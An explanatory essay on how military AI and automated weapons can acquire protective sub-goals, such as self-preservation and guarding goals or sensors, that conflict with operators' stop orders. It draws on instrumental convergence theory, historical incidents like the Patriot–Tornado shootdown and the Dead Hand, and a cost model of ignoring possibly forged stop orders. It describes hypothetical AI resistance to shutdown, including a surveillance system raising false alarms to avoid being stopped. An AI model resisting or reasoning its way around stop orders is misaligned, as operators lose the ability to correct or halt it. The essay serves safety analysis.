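# Why a military AI system might be given protective sub-goals that conflict with the wishes of its operators

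## What a defence mandate, a sub-goal and an operator are

Armed forces use software to watch airspace, to sort radar returns into friend and foe, and to aim weapons. Software that does this under a standing order to protect a country may also end up protecting its own power supply, data links and settings, and even the standing order. Its builders would hope for this against an enemy, but it becomes a hazard when the people in charge try to stop or change the system. Since the late 2000s, AI safety researchers have argued that almost any goal can lead to such behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it. They call this claim instrumental convergence.

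### A border air-defence system

In an invented example, a country uses a single AI system to run the air defences along its border. The system takes in radar returns, enemy radio emissions and the identification codes that friendly and civil aircraft transmit, and it monitors the condition of its own equipment. It controls where the radars point and when they transmit. It also controls jammers, which drown an attacker's radar or radio in noise, and interceptors, missiles that destroy aircraft or other missiles in flight. It tracks each flying object, estimates which are hostile, and assigns a jammer or an interceptor to each threat.

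The system's *defence mandate* is the standing task the country has set it, which is to protect the border and the people behind it from attack. Its *operators* are the people with authority to direct, correct and stop it. They are a crew at a command post who answer to a regional commander, who answers to the government. The crew can order the system to engage a particular track, and can change settings such as the area it covers or the criteria for calling a track hostile. They can also give a *stop order*, which is an order to hold fire (keep tracking but launch nothing), stand down (silence the radars and jammers and make the launchers safe) or switch off.

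### Goals, sub-goals and interference

A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake. A *sub-goal*, or instrumental goal, is something it pursues because doing so helps achieve another goal. If the border system's final goal is to stop every attack, then keeping the northern radar running and holding back some interceptors for a second wave are sub-goals.

The mandate and the final goal can differ. People issue the mandate in words, while the final goal is whatever actually steers the system's choices, and engineers can get the translation wrong. This worry is older than AI safety as a field. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues developed cybernetics, the science of feedback systems, while designing an anti-aircraft cannon in the Second World War (Bynum, *Norbert Wiener's Vision*). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener warned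 that if a machine plays a war game whose rules for victory differ from what a country really wants, it may well win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart" (reproduced in the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*).

Wiener's machine has the wrong goal, but a protective sub-goal can cause trouble even when the goal matches the mandate word for word. A *protective sub-goal* is a sub-goal of keeping the system, its links, its settings or its mission safe from interference. *Interference* is any outside act that stops, alters or blinds the system, whether by an enemy or by the system's own operators. If an enemy jams the northern radar or a crew member switches it off, the immediate effect is the same, and nobody can see the north. Software that scores situations only by how well the radars cover the border gives both the same low score.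 People tell the two apart at once by asking who did it and with what right, but the software does so only if somebody has built in that distinction.

### Refusal and resistance

Disobedience in a weapon can mean refusal or resistance. *Refusal* is not carrying out an order to act. For example, the crew orders a launch against a track, but the software matches the track's identification code to a scheduled airliner and does not fire an interceptor. *Resistance* is ignoring a stop order, or acting to prevent, delay or undo a stop or a change. For example, the crew orders the system to stand down when a ceasefire begins, but the radars keep transmitting and the launchers stay armed.

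*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a whitepaper by Colijn and Podar (2025), describes a very similar case of resistance. Commanders try to recall a unit as a situation calms down, but the unit carries on because the recall contradicts its objective to "defend at all costs". Colijn and Podar call this the stop button problem. In a less obvious case, a surveillance system raises false alarms so that nobody shuts it down for underperformance, which means it is acting to prevent a stop order before anyone has given one. Both cases are hypothetical, so they show what resistance would look like but not how often it happens.

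Refusal and resistance carry different risks. After a refusal the weapon is silent, and the cost, if the crew was right, is an attack that gets through. After resistance a live weapon is operating against the will of the people who answer for it. A system can also refuse an order and still be *corrigible*, the usual word for a system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off and does not work against their doing so. The software that withheld fire from the airliner may power down the moment the crew tells it to. (When a machine may lawfully refuse is a separate matter, for the law and military rules.)

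### Instrumental convergence

The standard source for the argument is a 2008 conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. In it, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a number of "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a chess robot. When he presented the paper in March 2008, Ron Arkin had just ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even chess robots can do harm, according to *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his lecture (Omohundro, 2009). A robot can't play chess without power, so if it ranks futures only by chess, it will rank a future in which somebody unplugs it near the bottom and rank actions that keep it running higher.

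A system with a goal has a reason to stay active when staying active serves that goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that nobody has to program this reason in, but adds that the argument does not show that every AI system will protect itself.

In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) listed what self-protection would involve: hardening the hardware, storing data redundantly and in several places, securing computers against intrusion, detecting deception and making copies. Most of these would be ordinary requirements for any military network. He thought the most precious part of a system was its utility function, the numerical score by which it ranks outcomes, because changing it could turn all the system's later behaviour against its present goal.

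The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. He also limited the claim about self-preservation to agents whose final goal extends some way into the future, a condition missing from the chess story. Such an agent can usually do more for its goal by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own survival.

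The two lists overlap heavily.

| Sub-goal | Omohundro | Bostrom | In the border system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Self-protection | Self-preservation | Keeping power, radars and command links working |
| Keeping the goal as it is | Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity | Guarding the settings that define the protected area and a hostile track |
| Keeping the measure of success accurate | Protecting the utility measurement system | No separate entry | Guarding sensor data against false tracks |
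| Getting more means | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition | More interceptors, radar time and radio spectrum |
| Using means better | Efficiency | Technological perfection | Fewer interceptors for each attacker |
| Reasoning better | Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement | More data, better tracking |

The sub-goals that matter most for a defence system are staying in operation, keeping its goal and guarding its sensor data, because each can conflict with a way that operators control the system. Operators stop it by cutting its power or its links, redirect it by changing its settings, and correct it by relabelling a track. However, Bostrom notes that the argument for goal-content integrity covers only final goals, since an agent will routinely want to revise its sub-goals as it learns more. The system should therefore accept an order to use a different radar, but it might resist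 an order to stop defending a province.

Resource acquisition matters less, at least for a system with a fixed stock of missiles and no way to get more. But one of Bostrom's examples closely resembles a border mandate. He argues that an agent that cared only about one small volume of space would have reason to gather resources from far outside it, partly to build ever stronger defences around it. He is writing about a superintelligence that can expand with very little effort, which no air-defence network can do.

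Philosophers disagree about how much the thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, restates it as a claim about what to expect when we don't know an agent's final goals. On his version, a sub-goal is convergent if a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue it. He finds some truth in the claim that power is such a sub-goal, but thinks the claim may have limited predictive use. He names Gallow and Thorstad among the philosophers who doubt the claim.

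### Bengio's military examples

In May 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio applied the argument to armed forces in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He suggested that military organisations building AI agents for cyberwar might find that more autonomy makes the agents stronger, and that harm could then come from a sub-goal nobody had set. In his example, an AI is supposed to destroy an enemy's IT infrastructure. It needs more experience and data to do that better, comes to treat enemy humans as obstacles, and behaves in ways its makers did not intend.

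In a follow-up, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio adds that people might give an AI a goal such as military victory, in which avoiding harm to humans is not an overriding imperative. He also responds to the argument that one can always unplug the machine by listing several obstacles: the system's design, a self-preservation goal it may have acquired in pursuit of other goals, and the incentives of the people who depend on its services. The last obstacle can arise even if the system is not very intelligent, since a country that depends on one air-defence system has its own reasons not to switch it off. In *Militaries will use AI to wage deadlier biological and chemical warfare*, a magazine essay published that November, Bengio called an AI that could fire missiles autonomously the most dangerous scenario he could imagine, and put it five to twenty years away.

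These are thought experiments, and in the cyberwar example the harm falls on the enemy population and no operator tries to stop it. Only the passage on unplugging makes the link to command. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) combines these ideas in a military setting: a system tasked with maintaining strategic deterrence might read ambiguous signals as threats and escalate faster than people can follow, and a sufficiently advanced one might treat any control mechanism as an obstacle and get round it. Bengio's argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* also concerns machines more intelligent than humans. Whether the worry extends to less advanced systems such as the border system depends on how they acquire the protective sub-goal.

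### Three routes to a protective sub-goal

Engineers can build in a protective sub-goal, a planning system can work it out from its goal, or training can instil it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes similar origins for self-preservation in AI agents. It suggests that people might deliberately give an AI this goal because they welcome the replacement of humanity or want a more human-like machine to talk to. Weapons engineers have a more practical motive, since equipment that fails as soon as it is jammed is useless.

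A system doesn't need intelligence to have protection built in. Suppose a timer restarts the border system's tracking software whenever that software stops responding. The timer contains no map of the border and no representation of an operator. If the crew halts the software by hand, and the designers never connected the halt command to the timer, the timer restarts the software half a minute later. This counts as resistance because it undoes the crew's stop, even though no part of the system did any reasoning.

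Developing a protective sub-goal through planning requires much more. The system needs a goal that reaches beyond the present moment, a way of comparing plans, and a model of the world that includes the system itself, so that it can predict what follows from its own shutdown. It also needs what *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls affordances, the range of actions open to it, and at least one of them must affect whether the shutdown happens. If any of these is missing, the system cannot develop the sub-goal this way. For example, a planner that only matches interceptors to missiles over the next forty seconds, with no command post in its model, cannot plan to keep the command post from interfering.

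For a protective sub-goal to come from training, the system must be able to learn, and protective behaviour must have earned reward or appeared in the training examples. The system does not have to work anything out when it acts. The same paper contrasts a chess program that searches through possible moves with a neural network that proposes one instantly, having absorbed a kind of implicit planning from its training. If every simulated campaign in which a radar stopped transmitting ended in a poor score, a network might learn to keep radars on, even when the crew later wants them off. Colijn and Podar describe a similar problem in a drone tasked with tracking enemy movements, which starts to follow aid convoys.

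Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, contrasts planning and training in philosophical terms. Some instrumental goals are conditions that become necessary once people impose an end on a machine over a long period. Others arise by accident where training, user inputs and infrastructure intersect. In practice, the routes are hard to tell apart from outside. A radar that stays on after a stand-down order looks the same whether a timer, a plan or a learned habit keeps it on. To fix it, however, engineers would need to rewire the timer, change the planner's goal or model, or retrain the network, depending on the cause.

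### What the operators wish

"The operators' wishes" can mean the order just given, the commander's intent, or the policy of the government the commander works for. The commander's intent is the purpose a commander states so that subordinates can act sensibly when their orders don't cover a situation or circumstances change.

All of these agree on a quiet night, but they can conflict during an incident. For example, the crew might order the border system to engage a drone that has strayed across the line. The regional commander's stated purpose is to shield a power station and save interceptors for missiles, and the government, in the middle of negotiations, has decided not to shoot at unarmed drones. Launching would obey the crew but go against both the commander's purpose and the government's decision. In another case, the crew orders the system to hold fire while friendly aircraft return,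 and a missile appears on course for a town. The commander would almost certainly want it shot down, so firing would serve the commander's intent but disobey the crew's order.

On Fourie's account, such conflicts are unsurprising. An AI system consists of hardware, trained models, a deployed service and the institutions around them, and people may impose different ends at each level. These ends can align, conflict or partly overlap, so almost any act of disobedience serves some level of command. For example, the unit that ignores its recall in Colijn and Podar's scenario is still doing what its commanders first told it to do.

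This is a good reason to define resistance as disobeying a stop order rather than as acting against anyone's deeper purpose. Software can obey a crew's order to hold fire without working out what the government would want. The drawback is that a stop order can be mistaken or come from the enemy.

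## Protective functions built in because an enemy will interfere

For most machines, the safe response to anything unexpected is to stop, as an industrial robot does when somebody opens the gate of its cage. If a weapon stopped as readily, an enemy could disable it by deliberately triggering that response. An enemy trying to get past an air-defence system can jam its links, capture its equipment, feed it false signals, or destroy it and the people who command it. Engineers therefore design military equipment to keep working, or at least to protect secret information, in conditions that would shut down a civilian machine.

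Many functions of this kind are decades old and work much like the restart timer described earlier. A sensor or timer detects a condition, and the equipment responds as its designers decided in advance. This causes problems when something other than an enemy produces the condition.

### When the radio link fails

A remotely piloted aircraft can lose its radio link because of jamming, bad weather, a hill in the way or a broken transmitter. Onboard software typically tracks the time since the last valid signal. When that time passes a limit, the aircraft follows a routine that the crew loaded before take-off, such as circling until contact returns, flying home along a set route, or landing. This guards against a crash or capture, but it can also conflict with what the crew now want. If the home airfield has come under attack, an aircraft set to return there will do so even if the crew want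 to divert it.

If attack drones returned home when jammed, the enemy would need only a jammer to turn back every attack. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have worked on drones that carry on instead. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, because the drone no longer needs a skilled pilot and a stable link all the way. Ukrainian forces expect such a drone only to come down within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not to hit a chosen part of it.

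The handover from pilot to software usually comes late in the flight. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets and Offering the Tech* (2026) describes drones that lock on to a vehicle or a person in the last several hundred metres and continue the strike under heavy jamming. Long-range drones must also navigate without satellite signals. According to the Ukrainian ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), onboard cameras compare roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images, and the drone switches from manual to autonomous control for the final approach.

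It is hard to say how common this has become. Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025 (Military Times, *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones*, 2026). By September 2026 the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Both figures cover drones of every type, so they don't measure how many finished an attack on their own. The evidence about what the newest designs can do is better. On 2 December 2026 Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, and *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

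How much control the operators give up depends on when the software takes over. Suppose a pilot picks out a truck, and the drone locks on at 300 metres while flying at 100 kilometres an hour. It hits about eleven seconds later. The only wish it can defeat is a change of mind in those eleven seconds, perhaps because a child has run out from behind the truck. A drone that searches for its own target after losing contact may be out of reach for far longer, and a ceasefire could begin in the meantime. (US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has rules for a lost link.)

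Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, want the AI in a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it, to respect cease-fire conditions. They also want a fallback or "kill switch" in case the AI misbehaves. Both requirements are reasonable, but a jammed drone can't receive news of a cease-fire or a kill command sent by radio. The design therefore creates a conflict with the operators' wishes, though a documented recall that failed because the drone was already operating on its own would be stronger evidence.

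Malfunctions are different from protective functions. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, veers off at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The software had locked on to the vehicle the crew wanted to hit, so no protective function was working against the crew.

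In 2024 and early 2025, difficulties with machine-learning drones led both armies to build large numbers of fibre-optic drones instead. These trail a thin glass cable back to the pilot, and a radio jammer has no effect on the signal inside it. The pilot can keep control until impact, though the cable can snag or break. Protection against jamming therefore takes control away from the operators only when the designers replace the link to the pilot instead of hardening it.

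### Anti-tamper measures

An enemy who captures a radar or recovers a crashed drone can copy it, read out the codes that identify friendly aircraft, or learn how to deceive the next one. Anti-tamper measures are meant to make this slow or impossible. When the device detects a sign of tampering, such as an opened case, a cut wire, an odd voltage or repeated wrong passwords, it erases its keys and software or locks itself permanently. A bank card that stops working after three wrong PINs relies on the same idea.

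Repairs and investigations can set off the same response. Say the border system has raised a false alarm, and a technician opens a radar cabinet to correct a setting but forgets to enter the service code first. The cabinet erases its memory, which disables the radar and destroys the log that might have explained the false alarm. Although the equipment has disabled itself, this counts as resistance as defined earlier, because it prevented the technician from making a change.

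Armed forces publish little about how such measures work. The closest historical case comes from Soviet nuclear forces. According to the former Soviet general Varfolomei Korobushin, if NATO troops were about to overrun a nuclear weapons site, the standard procedure was to destroy the weapons with special devices and mines "rather than use them". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises his testimony. The procedure shows why an army would want such measures, but it isn't evidence of a conflict with operators, because their orders required them to destroy the weapons.

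Permissive action links keep a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. They guard against thieves, but also against the weapon's own crew, such as an officer acting without orders. Podvig (2025) notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that early Soviet weapons had nothing similar. These locks restrict the people nearest the weapon to serve those above them, so whether they work against "the operators" depends on which level of command the term refers to.

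### Automatic self-defence

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's own transmissions, and the radar crew may have a minute or less to respond. Air-defence units therefore have modes in which software classifies an approaching object by its speed and flight path. If the track fits the profile of an attack on the unit itself, the software either fires an interceptor or prompts the crew to fire one. This protects the radar and everyone who depends on its cover, but it can also lead the unit to shoot down a friendly aircraft, against one of the commander's most basic wishes.

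On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, describes how it happened. The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer identified hostile missiles partly by their flight profile and partly by the absence of a reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. As the Tornado began its descent, its path matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, and the radar display showed a symbol for one coming straight at the battery. The aircraft did not answer an IFF challenge. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their self-defence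 rules allowed.

Several safeguards had already failed by then. The computer's profile for anti-radiation missiles was very broad because it covered the many types available around the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. A second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used might still have saved it, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications gear was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

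Training made matters worse because Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised against generic threats more than they practised spotting false alarms. The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot side. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The American account in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) puts more weight on the aircraft, attributing the misidentification to its failed IFF transponder, and says that the Patriot crew followed existing procedures and rules. Both accounts cite the transponder failure, but only the British one explains why so much depended on the transponder.

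The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means on its own, away from its headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves and nobody had ordered them to hold fire, so the case involves no refusal or resistance. The launch resulted from misplaced trust in a broad classification, combined with a fault in an aircraft.

Better communications might have helped, as the board believed, but they don't guarantee that operators will identify an aircraft correctly. In April 2003 Patriots also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

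### Keeping a response possible after command is cut off

A nuclear attack that killed a country's leaders first could prevent any order to retaliate. An enemy who believed this might be tempted to try it. The Soviet Union responded with a set of arrangements often called the Dead Hand, or Perimeter, after one of its parts.

From the early 1970s, the Soviet plan was to ride out an attack and then strike back. According to Podvig, the weapons physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the leadership could send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order without launching anything. The command centres then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders who were still in contact would decide whether to retaliate. A reserve command post could issue the order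 itself only if it had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost.

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is a way of delivering the launch order. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes command missiles that fly over the country and transmit the order directly to the silos, where surviving missiles lift off without any action by their crews. The existence of the command missiles is well established. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that American intelligence tracked a test on 13 November 1984 in which two missiles flew 40 minutes apart.

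The dispute is over whether the system could ever make the final decision to launch without a person. Blair wrote that it allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. RAND, an American research institute, also describes an automated system that needs no real-time command from the leadership. RAND lists a false indication of attack by that system as one of three ways an inadvertent nuclear war could start.

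*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-sponsored study, collects interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, who disagree about whether an automatic launch trigger entered service. Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors, which would launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Two of his superiors approved it, but the armed forces chief, Marshal Akhromeev, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who described the destruction of weapons at overrun sites, and it "was never realized". Another general said that work on such systems had stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But several interviewees said that the automatic trigger did enter service, for activation only in a crisis.

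These are recollections from years afterwards, and Surikov's survives only as a summary the interviewer wrote from notes. A Soviet document that Podvig cites is better evidence. It contains a complaint that the proposal for an automatic mode was getting too little attention, which would be strange if the mode were already in use. Even that proposal would have switched the system to automatic only during a crisis. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union never ran the system in automatic mode, though he thinks the capability existed in the 1980s, which is hard to square with Surikov's account.

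Less is certain about Russia today. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement documents to trace a large upgrade of a reserve command bunker in the Urals between 2018 and 2024. Podvig accepts that the upgrade happened but rejects the word "reactivated", because the bunker had never closed. A retired Russian general who worked on the site has written that it can now operate in an automatic mode. This doesn't mean that anyone has switched the mode on, and in 2025 Podvig said it was "unknown" how much freedom the reserve post's operators would have.

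He also doubts that the difference matters much at this point in the chain. An officer deep inside a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does little that a wire from the light to the lock could not do. But an incident he takes from a book by the former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich suggests that human judgement can help. The command centre of the Soviet missile forces once sent out a preliminary command by mistake, and one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The other divisions recognised the error, but an automatic link would have raised their readiness too.

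Such an arrangement can defeat its operators' decision not to retaliate. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have dismissed a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion as an accident. But if that explosion cut their communications after they had sent the preliminary command, the reserve post might find every condition met while the leaders were alive and trying to say no. This has never happened, but it would be a real conflict with the operators, and one they had accepted in advance. They gave up some of their power to refuse later so that an enemy could not count on silencing them.

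### When operators leave the same traces as an enemy

All four functions respond to a *signature of interference*, a pattern that an enemy's action usually leaves behind. Operators can leave the same pattern. In the invented border system it might happen like this:

| Function | Signature | An enemy's act | The operators' act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-link routine | No valid signal for 30 seconds | Jamming the command link | Unplugging the link to stop the launchers |
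| Anti-tamper | Cabinet open, no service code | Stripping a captured radar | Opening the radar to correct a setting |
| Self-defence mode | Fast object descending towards the radar, no IFF reply | Firing an anti-radiation missile | Sending a damaged aircraft home by that route |
| Response without command | Command post silent, explosions nearby | Destroying the command post | Evacuating the post after an accident at an ammunition store |

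How often a protective function goes against the operators' wishes depends on what is triggering it at the time. Imagine that in a month of fighting the border system loses its command link 100 times, 90 times through jamming, nine times through faults and once because the crew disconnected it to stop the system. If the launchers carry on after every loss, they go against the crew's wishes in one case out of 100. Then a ceasefire begins and the jamming stops. The next month there are ten losses, nine from faults and one from the crew, so the same rule goes against the crew's wishes in one case out of ten. The rule is now ten times as likely to be wrong each time the link is lost, at the point when a stop order matters most.

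Designers can make a function harder to set off by requiring two conditions at once. If a friendly aircraft looks like a missile on one approach in 100, and IFF fails at random to answer one challenge in 100, both should happen together only once in 10,000 approaches. But the British inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF challenge during its entire mission. If its IFF was not working throughout, one condition was already met before the descent began, and the odds for that aircraft were one in 100. A single event could also have met both Soviet conditions, since an explosion can register as confirmation of an attack and cut the line to the leaders.

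Another approach is to mark the operators' interventions in a way that an enemy can't copy. Before cutting the link, the crew would send a code telling the launchers to treat the loss of contact as an order to stop. The code has to arrive while the link still works, and the launchers must be able to verify it.

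## Telling a genuine stop order from a forged one

On the night of 22 October 1943, German night-fighter pilots defending the city of Kassel heard two controllers on the radio, one of whom was working for the British. The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* (1946) describes the scheme, codenamed Corona, in which fluent German speakers mimicked the real controllers and gave the pilots contrary instructions. The impostors could send fighters to the wrong city or forge a stand-down order by telling them to land at once. When the real controller warned his pilots about the other voice and lost his temper, the impostor said, "The Englishman is now swearing." This account came from the British Air Ministry just after the war and may exaggerate the chaos. The pilots could not safely obey every order they heard, but doubting them all would have left them without direction from their own controller.

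Engineers use the term *spoofing* for sending false signals or orders that pass for genuine ones. An air-defence system that takes stop orders by radio is vulnerable to it. If the system obeys every stop order, an enemy who can imitate the crew can switch it off before a raid, but if it treats stop orders as suspect, it may ignore genuine ones from the crew.

### Obeying every order, or almost none

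Some trains obey a stop order without checking who sent it. Polish trains have an emergency stop function that responds to three tones on a known radio frequency, and according to an expert quoted in Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*, anyone with 30 dollars' worth of radio equipment can send them. In August 2023 somebody did, and at least 20 trains stopped near Szczecin. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, over further signals that weekend. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of a similar weakness in American freight trains. The radio link to the device at the rear of the train uses only a checksum, which catches transmission errors but doesn't establish who sent the message, so an outsider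 can send brake commands.

For a railway this is less foolish than it sounds. A false stop usually costs some delay, whereas a missed one may cost a collision, so it makes sense to stop first and ask questions afterwards. (Even then, a false stop isn't always harmless. The warning quoted by Luczak, in *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, includes brake failure among the possible effects.)

The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda went to the other extreme and rejected a genuine surrender order. Langbart's *Onoda of the Jungle* (2023) recounts that he arrived on the Philippine island of Lubang late in the Second World War with orders never to surrender, and kept fighting there until 1974. Leaflets announced the end of the war, and some carried a surrender order from the general commanding Japan's army in the Philippines, but Onoda and his companions examined it and decided it was a fake. Relatives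 appealed to him over loudspeakers during at least four searches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiroo Onoda dies at 91; last Japanese soldier to surrender after WWII*. He told a Japanese traveller who found him that he would stop only for "an order that relieves me of my duty" (quoted in WGBH's *Japanese soldier who fought on for 29 years after WWII dies*, 2014). The government then tracked down his wartime commander, by then a bookseller, who flew to the island and gave the order in person.

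Islanders later accused Onoda and his men of killing up to 30 civilians. His caution was reasonable in 1945, when the enemy had good reason to print false leaflets, but he applied the same test for 29 years while the chance of a trick shrank to almost nothing. He also had a transistor radio and access to newspapers, so he may have known more than he admitted. Someone who would rather carry on can use doubt about an order as an excuse.

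### When ignoring an order is cheaper

How much doubt is reasonable depends on how often stop orders are forgeries and on what each mistake costs. Suppose that the border system is expecting a raid. Obeying a forged stop order lets the raid through, at a cost of 100. Ignoring a genuine one costs 20, perhaps because the system wastes interceptors or endangers a friendly aircraft. If *p* is the share of stop orders that are forgeries, obeying costs 100*p* on average and ignoring costs 20(1 − *p*). Ignoring becomes cheaper when

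100*p* > 20(1 − *p*), or *p* > 20/120,

which is one order in six, or about 16.7 percent. In general the threshold is the cost of ignoring a genuine order divided by the sum of the two costs.

The system may weigh mistakes differently from its operators. If its scoring penalizes every attacker that gets through but barely penalizes disobeying the crew, it might assign a penalty of 5 to ignoring a genuine order. The threshold then drops to 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. Suppose one stop order in ten is forged. Obeying has an average penalty of 10. Ignoring the order has an average penalty of 18 on the operators' scale, so they want the system to obey, but 4.5 on the system's scale, so it ignores the order. Both use the same estimate of the forgery risk, so the conflict would remain even if that estimate were exact.

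The threshold also depends on the situation. During a ceasefire, a raid is unlikely, so obeying a forged stop order carries little risk, but a launch against the crew's orders could restart the war.

| Situation (invented costs) | Obeying a forged stop | Ignoring a genuine stop | Ignoring is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid expected, operators' prices | 100 | 20 | 16.7% forged |
| Raid expected, system's prices | 100 | 5 | 4.8% forged |
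| Ceasefire | 10 | 200 | 95.2% forged |
| Train | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% forged |

A system with one fixed threshold will therefore be wrong at some point, and Onoda's mistake was of this kind. (The off-switch game, a well-known mathematical model of shutdown, deals with a machine that is unsure what a person wants, whereas here the machine is unsure who is speaking.)

An enemy can exploit the calculation even if the system never obeys a forged order. If the crew sends ten genuine stop orders in a month, two forgeries bring the forged share to exactly one in six, and a third brings it to 23 percent, past the operators' threshold. With the system's own weighting of the two errors, a single forgery is enough. If the enemy sends 90, obeying every order would mean a loss of 9,000 and ignoring every order a loss of only 200. Ignoring them all is then the better policy, but it leaves the crew unable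 to stop its own weapons by radio.

An attacker could gain a good deal if forged stop orders led a radar to reject genuine ones. Crews silence a radar partly to hide it from anti-radiation missiles, so a radar that no longer accepts the order to go silent is an easy target. Forgeries are also cheap when the only equipment needed is a radio.

### What a signature proves, and what it leaves open

The usual remedy is a *digital signature*. The crew keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a short code from the text of each order. The launchers hold a matching public key, which can check the code but can't produce one. An enemy who captures a launcher therefore can't use its key to forge orders. If the signed text includes the time, the launchers can also reject a stop order that the enemy recorded on Monday and replayed on Thursday.

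Signatures let the launchers discard all 90 forgeries, none of which carries a valid one, and obey the ten genuine orders. They would have defeated Corona too, because an impostor who can copy an accent still can't produce a signature without the private key. The Germans had to rely on voices, and when they replaced the men giving the orders with women, the RAF put German-speaking women on the air.

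*Stolen keys* bring the original problem back in a worse form. A thief would send one forged order rather than 90, and can save it for the moment of the raid. One forged order among ten genuine ones is 9.1 percent of the total, which is under the operators' threshold, so the launchers should obey it. The crew can replace a key it knows to be stolen, but the order to replace it also needs a signature, and the thief may send that order first. Requiring two people to sign makes theft harder, but it also makes a genuine stop slower, and impossible if one of them is dead.

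A soldier forced at gunpoint to sign a stop order produces the same valid signature as on any other day. Some alarm systems have a duress code, which appears to switch the alarm off while calling for help, and a command post could have something similar. But then the launchers would have to treat certain correctly signed stop orders as orders to continue, and a mistake in that code would lock the crew out.

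Broken links hurt genuine orders more than forged ones, because only the genuine ones need to arrive. According to The War Illustrated, British jamming in 1943 was so effective that German controllers turned to Morse code, and at one stage broadcast continuous music that they interrupted briefly to give an order. A signature makes an order more vulnerable to jamming because it adds digits, and a single wrong digit makes the check fail unless the radio can correct it. If jamming damages two of the crew's ten orders, the launchers receive 92 messages that fail the check, of which 90 are forgeries. Ignoring all 92 is the right choice because nearly all are forgeries, but it means missing two genuine stop orders.

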